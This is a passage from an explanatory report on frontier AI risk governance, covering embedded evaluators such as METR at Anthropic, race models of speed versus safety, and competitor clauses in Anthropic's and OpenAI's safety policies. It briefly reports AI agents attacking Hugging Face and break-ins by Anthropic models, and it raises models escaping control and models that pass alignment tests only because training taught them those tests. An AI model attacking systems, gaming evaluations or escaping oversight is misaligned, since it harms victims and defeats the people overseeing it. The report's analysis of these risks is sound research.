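METR's reviews of Anthropic's earlier reports were similarly mixed. In May it agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. METR pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". It also objected that the report considered only full automation, when partial automation could already speed up research a great deal.

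### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. An ordinary reviewer reads the document the company has written, whereas an embedded evaluator can ask an engineer whether a safeguard was running on a given day and then check the records.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. The company compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models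 are built. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's findings but can still redact some narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and METR is the only evaluator at the highest. Evaluators at the middle level will see less but can publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked.

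These terms came out of a dispute. A few days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about what evaluators could not see. OpenAI has also promised embedded evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Governments have also begun to press companies to hire outside auditors.

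METR already had some experience of this work. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic and found weaknesses in how the company monitored its AI agents (METR, 2026). In February and March, METR also ran a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether the missing material is a trade secret or the main evidence.

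METR's November findings on automated research came from the largest embedded project so far, in which four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions, but said that the material was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their own research. METR disclosed that some of the findings that mattered most to its view of the risk were missing. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

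Two weeks later, OpenAI published a study of the same question. On a similar measure, it found only a small increase in the pace of progress. This may reflect a real difference between the companies, since METR studied only Anthropic. But OpenAI's report on itself gives readers more data for comparing the figures than METR's independent investigation does. An embedded evaluator may learn a lot and still be unable to show the public the evidence for its findings.

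Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the lack of standards is a deeper problem than the lack of access. Accountants can audit a company's books because companies report their income in standard ways, but AI developers make no standard claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. Good results on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on those tests. For now, an audit of a safety case is mostly one group of experts giving its opinion of another group's opinion. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that researchers can debate it and develop standards.

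Independence is difficult too, because few people can do this work and many of them know each other. METR takes no money from AI companies, and none of its employees owned Anthropic shares during the November project. But Mother Jones reports that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the work. The co-author declined it, and METR has since changed its rules to require anyone who receives such an offer to withdraw. Anthropic's conflict rules don't mention job offers or friendships, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

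Cotra, for example, is married to Christiano, the member of OpenAI's oversight committee. A rule like Anthropic's would keep Cotra from reviewing OpenAI but would let METR do so with other staff. A stricter rule might exclude most qualified reviewers. METR has had trouble hiring enough researchers even though it has the money to pay them, and a new evaluator without industry connections would probably have less of the expertise the job requires.

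### Scores for the companies' rules

Some outsiders grade the published rules, which they can do without access. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The criteria came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and were grouped by how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs the process. A framework that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would score only 52%.

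A company with a poor score could therefore improve a good deal by copying its competitors, which should be fairly easy. It would still fall far short of what the researchers expect, because on many points no company has a good rule to copy. The study is a better guide to the rules than to the risk, because a company can write an excellent framework and ignore it, or take sensible precautions that it never wrote down. Some companies have also changed their documents since the study, including Anthropic, which rewrote its own two months later.

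The AI Safety Index grades companies on what they do as well as what they write. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks a panel of independent experts to assign the letter grades. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Letter grades are easy to understand and publicise, so they may embarrass a company into improving, but they depend on how much weight the experts give each kind of conduct. They also don't show whether the residual risk of a particular model is acceptable.

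### When a review is only a formality

Suppose the building firm hires an outside inspector but lets the foreman choose which guardrail joints the inspector tests. The inspector arrives after the platforms have opened and has no power to close them. The firm can truthfully tell its customers that it had an independent inspection, even though the inspection did almost nothing to protect anybody.

The problem embedded evaluators can best correct is that developers choose which evidence reviewers see. Even the prospect of an outsider looking through the records can help. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search that found three break-ins by its models had missed some transcripts. The company noticed the gap in August because it had to assemble a complete set for METR, which hadn't yet examined anything. The missed transcripts contained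 a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

A late review can have a subtler defect, which is that it relies on evidence that was not available at launch. When METR assessed the February report in May, it agreed with Anthropic partly because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests had found the model incapable of research in important areas, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any. On the evidence in the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. A reviewer who had to answer before the launch, without those three months of further evidence, might well have objected.

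The reviews of the August report came even later relative to the models they covered. METR published its findings on automated research 16 weeks after the date they were meant to apply, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days after that. Late reviews still have some effect. METR expected Anthropic to correct its February report in response to criticism, and a company has a reason to write a better argument if it knows an expert will read it.

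The power to delay is the hardest to obtain, because a company would have to give up control of its own schedule. Bank examiners have it indirectly, since they work for regulators who can order a bank to change its practices. METR's team at Anthropic has desks and laptops like an examiner's, but its main power is to publish. That power may be considerable over a company that is about to sell shares and presents itself as careful. But if a reviewer rejected a Risk Report outright, Anthropic's policy would not require the company to withdraw the model, postpone the next one or answer the criticism.

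## How a rival changes the calculation

A company may accept that its next model is too risky and still go ahead, reasoning that a rival would soon build a similar one. This argument from marginal risk is sometimes right, depending on how much safer a delay would make the company's own model, how dangerous the rival's would be, and how likely the rival is to use the delay to finish first.

### A test for a single delay

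Suppose a leader and one rival are both building a system that could cause a catastrophe, and only the first system to arrive matters. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if the leader goes on now, and *a′* the chance if it first delays to improve its safeguards. Let *b* be the chance if the rival arrives first, and *q* the chance that the delay allows this. The delay lowers the total risk when:

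(1 − *q*)*a′* + *qb* < *a*

In an invented example, the leader's risk is 5% now (*a*) and 2% after a delay (*a′*), and the rival's is 10% (*b*). If the delay gives the rival a 20% chance of arriving first, the total risk is 3.6%, so waiting is safer. If it gives the rival a 50% chance, the total is 6%, so going ahead is safer. The two options are equally risky when the rival's chance of arriving first is (*a* − *a′*) ÷ (*b* − *a′*), which is 37.5% here.

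| Chance of catastrophe if the rival arrives first | Break-even *q* if delay cuts the leader's risk from 5% to 2% | Break-even *q* if delay cuts it from 5% to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 2.2% |

If the rival is no more dangerous than the leader is now, the delay lowers the risk for any *q* below 1. At worst, the rival arrives first and the public faces the same 5% risk it would have faced without the delay. So a company that wants to justify hurrying on safety grounds has to show that its rival is more dangerous, not just that someone else will build the same thing.

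If an American company delays and another American company overtakes it, the delay still reduces the risk as long as the second company is about as careful. A short delay probably gives Chinese developers little chance of finishing first, so the case for hurrying depends on believing that a Chinese system would be far more dangerous or that the delay would achieve very little.

### What the test leaves out

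The leader estimates all four numbers itself and has an interest in the result, and few companies think they are more careless than their rivals. If the leader raises its estimate of the rival's risk from 5% to 20%, the break-even point drops from 100% to 16.7%.

The test also assumes that the rival cannot win if the leader proceeds without delay. If the rival already has a 20% chance of winning in that case, the risk without a delay is 6%, and waiting is more dangerous only if it raises the rival's chance above 50%.

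More seriously, the calculation leaves out the possibility that both systems will eventually exist. Suppose the leader finishes now with a 5% risk of catastrophe and the rival finishes later with an independent 10% risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 14.5%. If the leader delays and cuts its own risk to 2%, the total falls to 11.8%, whoever arrives first. Hurrying helps only if the winner can stop the other system or protect people from it. Amodei believes that carefully built AI will be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. If he is right, arriving first has some safety value, but how much depends on how quickly such defences would work.

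The rival may also respond to the delay. It might see an opening and speed up, or feel less pressure and take more care. If the leader's delay lowered the rival's risk from 10% to 6%, the break-even point would rise from 37.5% to 75%.

Finally, the test covers only one delay and one kind of harm. Several short delays could each pass the test even if together they let a rival take the lead. The test also leaves out the benefits people lose by waiting and the harm an authoritarian government could do with a system that worked perfectly.

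### Why competing teams cut safety

Economists and philosophers have built models in which the rival makes decisions too. The best-known early one is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to adopt, which slows it down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, describes a team's score as its capability minus the capability it gives up for safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level determines the chance of disaster.

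The teams also differ in how much they would mind losing. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity, *e*. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*. If all the teams know one another's capabilities and the best team leads the next by Δ, the leader chooses this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

safety = Δ ÷ *e*

Suppose the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. The second team could overtake it only by dropping its own safety to just under 0.4, which would give it a 40% chance of a success worth 1. If it let the leader win, it would have an 80% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of 0.4, so the second team has no reason to overtake.

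Now suppose enmity is 1, so the second team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. It would give up all its safety to win, and the leader has to cut its own safety level to 0.4 to stay ahead. The chance of disaster triples to 60%, although neither team has become less skilled.

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can also increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill for winning. When differences in skill are large, a good team can take precautions and still win. But in their model each team chooses only once and cannot react, so it poorly describes companies that release models every few weeks.

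### More companies, and racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) added the economics of the industry. In its model, companies race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of being first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays success.

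As more companies enter, each one spends a larger share of its resources on speed. Even if the industry's total resources stay the same, AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Competition may therefore give customers a cheaper product but also a higher chance of catastrophe, which is a problem for the usual view that competition is good for the public.

The model also has a critical number of companies, below which a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, every company expects achieving AGI to do it more harm than good, but they all race anyway. To take an invented example, suppose a safe success is worth 10 to the company that achieves it, a catastrophe costs every company 20, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. The winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. A company that drops out and lets an equally dangerous rival win still faces the same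 risk of catastrophe but has no chance of the prize, so its expected payoff is −8. Each company therefore prefers to win, although they would all be better off if nobody built the system and every payoff were zero.

A company in this position could sincerely want the whole industry to stop and still refuse to stop alone. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says companies may therefore support regulation out of self-interest, since a common rule frees them from having to keep pace with rivals. This would explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, though we still couldn't tell which of them believe their own warnings.

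If one company makes a credible promise to go more slowly and spend more on safety, its competitors in this model slow down too, presumably because they gain less from extra speed when a rival has slowed down. Such a promise can leave every company better off, but a company that can rewrite its own safety policy may have trouble convincing anyone that it will keep its promise.

More money always brings AGI closer, but when there are few companies it can also lower the risk, because they can afford both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

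### How far one company's restraint goes

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to quantify these effects. His model covers the period between AI that can automate the programming side of AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable. Each devotes a fixed 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

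A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys what they all have at stake. A company that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5. Gan took the basic scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

Each company will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the accumulated danger by at least this much:

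*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much they dislike waiting, κ is the value of a head start, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term contains *N* because each company counts only its own loss from a catastrophe, which is a third of what the three would lose together. The second term is the advantage a company would give up to its rivals by waiting. With Gan's figures, the terms are 0.75% and 7.5%, so a month of delay has to remove about 8.3% of danger. If one rule bound all three companies, none would give up an advantage by waiting, and 0.25% would be enough.

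| Situation in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies race | 95% | 81% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| One of the three almost stops | 35% at each of the other two | 57% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 53% |
| A common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Three companies, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 12% |
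| A common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 6% |

If one company almost stops in this case, its rivals also slow down, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, only 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. With a smaller prize, rivals might respond to slight restraint by speeding up, so the hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues does not hold in every race.

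Gan's common rule is close to a halt, stretching the 18 months to 69. He chose it to maximise the companies' joint payoff, without counting what patients or customers would lose. He also found that companies would slow to the same pace if they all published their capability research immediately, since none could then get ahead. In practice, they would publish late or hold something back, and foreign rivals could read the results too.

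The percentages are much less reliable than the mechanism. Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, then adjusted the value of a head start until they did, so the model is not evidence that real companies race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69. If that chance is below about 12%, the companies would exceed the assumed speed even with no prize for arriving first. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for catastrophe, although they do not assume as rapid a takeoff as the model does.

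The benefit of delay also depends on companies learning something useful while they wait. Without safety learning in Gan's model, slower development only exposes people to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the race. In the test for a single delay, *a′* would then be no lower than *a*.

### What rivals know about each other

The best-known surprise in *Racing to the precipice* is that the race becomes more dangerous when the teams know more about one another. A team that knows exactly how far behind it is can work out how much safety it must give up to win.

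In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and models two companies in the same position. In the model, once the risk is high enough, each company wants to stop if the other does, but neither wants to stop first.

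If each company immediately sees when the other stops, the race always ends at a limited level of technology. If they find out very slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain eventually. When each thinks the other is quite likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, racing is the only stable outcome. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also tempt a company to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped.

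*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can slow down and start again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger appears when the leading company gets ahead of that research. Both companies race if the risk is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs can depend on what each company expects the other to do.

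Self-interest alone, however, offers little protection. Suppose the companies' profits would grow by 4% a year if both raced and 2% if both kept pace with safety research. They would be better off both keeping pace only if racing carried a yearly risk of disaster above 2%. At 1% a year, which adds up to almost 10% over a decade, both would prefer to race. This model assumes they consider only their own lost profits, and they would be more cautious if they also cared about anyone else.

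Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. A company that can use a new model internally for months before its rivals learn of it can build a large lead before they respond. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour openness about internal capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues disagree mostly because the teams in their analysis choose only once, so a team can use information only to decide how much safety to cut. Companies that compete repeatedly can also use it to reward restraint. Today's AI industry looks more like the repeated game, but the end of a race could resemble the single choice if the winner expected a permanent advantage.

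### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each participant played a technology company competing against one other player. In every round, a Safe choice moved the player forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half.

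The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Unsafe choices also earned more points in each round, but the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything. Depending on the group, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90% for a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, and proportionally lower for one who had chosen it less often.

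Suppose a race in the 90% group lasts nine rounds. Each player earns 59 points if both always choose Safe, but an average of 6.8 if both always choose Unsafe. If one player always chooses Safe, the other can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once, with only a 10% risk of losing it. A player who always chooses Safe against a rival who always chooses Unsafe gets 5.4 points. As in the formal models, both players do better if both choose Safe, but each is tempted to choose Unsafe.

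From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

The strongest pattern in the main analysis was that players imitated their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Simpler versions of the analysis gave an odds ratio of about 2.3.

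The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and was not significant when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, so "drives" overstates the evidence.

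Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people take more risks with competition than without it. The danger fell only on the player who caused it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm people who had no part in the decision. The result fits the idea that restraint and recklessness both spread between competitors, but two strangers playing for a few pounds are in a very different situation from a board of directors.

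### Whether competition can raise safety

Amodei calls the hopeful alternative a "race to the top". He means that a careful company should show that good practices are possible and make its rivals want to copy them, not that it should rush to finish before a careless one. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

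This is plausible, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety. But the evidence is Amodei's recollection, and he runs the company the theory justifies. He doesn't say how many recruits made a difference or which practices spread. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that leading speeds up the whole field.

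Developers visibly imitate some of each other's safety practices. The main American developers now publish safety frameworks, and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators after Anthropic did. Government pressure may explain part of this, and copying a document is easier than delaying a launch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found limited evidence on how well such voluntary measures work in the long run.

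Even if companies did compete to put more into safety, they might use some of the gain to go faster. In Gan's model, when safety's share of every company's computing power rises from 5% to 25%, racing companies also increase their capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but the same increase under a common rule would lower it to 4%.

Customers are likely to reward some kinds of safety more than others. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its records, because a leak would hurt the bank. The bank has much less reason to pay for protection against a biological attack on strangers. CNAS (2026), an American think tank that studies national security, notes that developers' business models could increase or reduce customers' demand for safety.

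Competition can also delay a launch. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that companies may wait for a rival to take the first risk so that they can learn from its experience. Under other conditions, the advantage of moving first leads them to release too early, and this becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. The leading American AI systems are close in ability, and if they are also alike in design and weaknesses, the paper's model implies a greater risk of premature release.

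Liability could give developers a more direct financial reason to be cautious. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, calculates how much of the damage a developer would have to bear before waiting became worthwhile, and argues that the race will not stop unless developers bear that much. But a company can lose only what it owns. If it is worth $1 trillion and causes $10 trillion of damage, at least nine-tenths of the loss falls on other people. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no courts to enforce liability.

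*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes mandatory insurance for catastrophic risks. An insurer gains nothing when its client wins a race, so it could insist on minimum safeguards the client would be tempted to skip. This might work for large cyberattacks, where damage is costly but survivable. The insurer would still need to estimate the residual risk before setting a premium, and developers have so far offered little more than phrases such as "very low".

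## Safety policies that depend on what competitors do

No insurer or court holds AI developers to a minimum standard, so they set their own, and some let it vary with what their rivals do. Such a rule is a competitor clause. Suppose the building firm promises strong guardrails on every platform but reserves the right to fit cheaper ones if a competitor starts working without any. The value of the promise then depends on who decides that the competitor has done so and how cheap the new guardrails may be.

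### Anthropic's promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, so beyond ASL-3 it had promised to pause unless it met standards it had not yet written.

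By 2025, a footnote to the promise allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons or replace them with something at least as strong. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One is that a developer whose models could automate AI research should be able to argue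 convincingly that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe.

### When Anthropic must delay

An appendix to the current policy restores part of the old promise in certain situations:

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
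| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is significantly better and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | No |

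The table has no row for a close race in which one competitor is careless. In such a race, Anthropic has no duty to delay, although the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest there. One careless company is enough to remove Anthropic's duty to match the careful ones. A rival can also end the duty that comes with a lead by skipping precautions and catching up.

Uncertainty about competitors also counts against delay. If Anthropic cannot tell whether a Chinese company is about to build a highly capable model, it lacks clear evidence of a lead. If it cannot tell how careful that company is, it lacks strong evidence that all its competitors are safe. Anthropic admits that it will often have too little information and will have to use its judgement.

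"Highly capable" has the same meaning here as in the rule on external review, so when Anthropic narrowed the definition in July 2026, it also narrowed the situations in which it must delay. Even if Cotra is right that the company has already crossed that threshold, it probably has no duty to delay, because OpenAI and Google are too close behind for it to have a clear lead.

In April 2026, after questions from readers, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate. The policy now adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix does not cover, though outsiders could hardly show that it had broken such a promise.

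### OpenAI's clause and the EU Code

OpenAI starts from the opposite default. Its 2025 framework requires safeguards at each capability threshold, then allows the company to loosen them if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI sets four conditions:

1. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
2. It must judge that loosening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
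3. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI announced it. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that releases a dangerous system. The framework itself also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it, so OpenAI could in principle invoke the clause over an unreleased model.

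A company can weaken its safeguards substantially and still meet the requirement to stay more protective than its rival. In the earlier power-grid example, suppose the rival's safeguards stop 50% of the added successful attacks. OpenAI could go from stopping 90% to stopping 55% and still be more protective, but the successful attacks added by its own model would rise from 0.04 to 0.18 a year. To meet the condition on overall risk, it would have to argue that most of those attackers would have succeeded with the rival's model anyway.

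Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. The clause's conditions do not apply to that judgement, so a rival's release could make an OpenAI launch look more acceptable without OpenAI publicly announcing that it had adjusted its requirements.

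Uncertainty about a rival therefore has opposite effects at the two companies. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it can confirm that the rival is careless, while Anthropic has to delay only once it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. OpenAI's wording is stricter on this point. But one careless competitor could release both companies from part of their obligations, even if each were willing to match the other.

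The EU's Code of Practice, which both companies have signed, uses comparison more narrowly. The 2025 text lets signatories skip some checks, including independent external evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have passed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The signatory must also know the reference model in detail, which will rarely be possible with a rival's closed model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests of dangerous abilities. A rival's reckless release would therefore not lower the standard, although an old model that nobody had assessed under the Code could still serve as a reference.

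Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have invoked its competitor clause. Anthropic wrote in July that the situation it fears, in which careful companies pause while careless ones continue, had not arisen. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused some of its training. It is now rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the clause may change.

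### Testing the marginal-risk argument

The fullest version of the marginal-risk argument for going ahead has four premises: competitors will build an equally capable system anyway, their safeguards are weaker, one company's absence would not lower the total risk, and its presence does some good.

The claim that others will build it anyway is the best supported, at least for the near future, because the leading American companies are often only weeks apart. But when they build it also matters. If a rival would take six months to catch up, holding back gives people six months to repair software or improve safeguards. The claim is also partly circular. If Anthropic continues because OpenAI will, and OpenAI continues because Anthropic will, each may be right about the other, but neither has shown that the system would arrive just as soon if both stopped.

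Establishing that a rival's safeguards are weaker is harder. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies' thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare them or to verify whether a model has crossed one. A company knows far more about its own precautions than about its rivals', yet it may overrate even its own, as Anthropic did when its biological filters were off for 11 months. If the rival is only as dangerous as the company, then under the delay test the company has no safety reason to hurry.

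Whether one company's withdrawal would lower the total risk depends on the type of danger. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one model that will provide it. Suppose three equally capable models each have an independent 10% chance of containing a weakness that criminals can exploit. The chance that at least one model is exploitable is 27.1%. If one company withdraws, that chance falls to 19%. The third company therefore adds about 8 percentage points, nearly as much as the 10 it would add on its own. If all three models share the same weakness, however, one company's withdrawal makes no difference.

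The argument is weaker for loss of control. If a rival has built a model that might escape, building a second one still adds risk. Google lets its decision-makers consider rivals' models when they judge misuse, where the comparison makes some sense, but OpenAI's clause applies to every category its framework tracks, including AI that improves itself. In Gan's model of the race, the chance of catastrophe fell when one of three companies almost stopped, which contradicts the premise that one company's restraint makes no difference.

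Some evidence suggests that a careful company's presence does good. In explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Some companies also installed similar filters against biological weapons, and the ideas behind the policies helped inform laws in California, New York and the EU. But Anthropic had this influence while its policy still included the promise to pause. The evidence therefore supports having a company with firm rules at the frontier more than it supports having one whose rules depend on its rivals.

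If Anthropic relies partly on this argument when industry-wide risk is high, its Risk Report must set out how its rivals compare, the benefits of continuing, and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. These rules, like the extra approval by the board and the Trust, make the argument easier to challenge, but they do not limit how much risk it can justify.

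### How small steps add up

Even if every company applies the marginal-risk argument honestly, the total risk can keep rising. Suppose the riskiest system available has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and companies agree that a new system may be at most 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available. The first company releases a system with a risk of 1.1%. Its rival now compares its own system with that one and releases at 1.21%. After *n* such releases:

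risk = 1% × 1.1ⁿ

The risk reaches about 2.6% after ten releases, 6.7% after twenty and 17% after thirty. The first release adds only 0.1 percentage points and the tenth about 0.24, so each company can truthfully say that it barely changed the existing risk. But every release raises the baseline against which the next is judged, and nothing lowers it again.

In practice, risk would not rise this steadily, since some new models are safer than older ones. But releases can come close together, as in November 2026, when three American companies released flagship models within ten days. If each model had been 10% riskier than the one before, the risk would have risen by a third before an outside reviewer could have finished assessing the first.

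An absolute limit would stop the ratchet. In this example, a limit of 1.5% would allow four releases but not the fifth, which would reach 1.61%. A fixed baseline also helps. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks is set relative to a world without generative AI, so the baseline does not rise when a competitor releases something dangerous.

OpenAI's clause offers partial protection because it requires the company's safeguards to stay more protective than those of the rival it cites. But the risk can still rise if models become more capable while the safeguards stay the same. OpenAI must also avoid "meaningfully" increasing the overall risk, but each 10% step might pass that test. Anthropic's obligation to report absolute risk should make a long rise visible, but the company rates risk in words, so a risk could grow from 1% to 2.6% and still be rated "low".

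### The dispute over Anthropic's change

Anthropic says in its defence that it could not keep the old promise honestly, because some of the safeguards it had planned for later levels were probably more than any single company could achieve. It cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. RAND called its highest security standard "currently not possible" and thought that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply, but says this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

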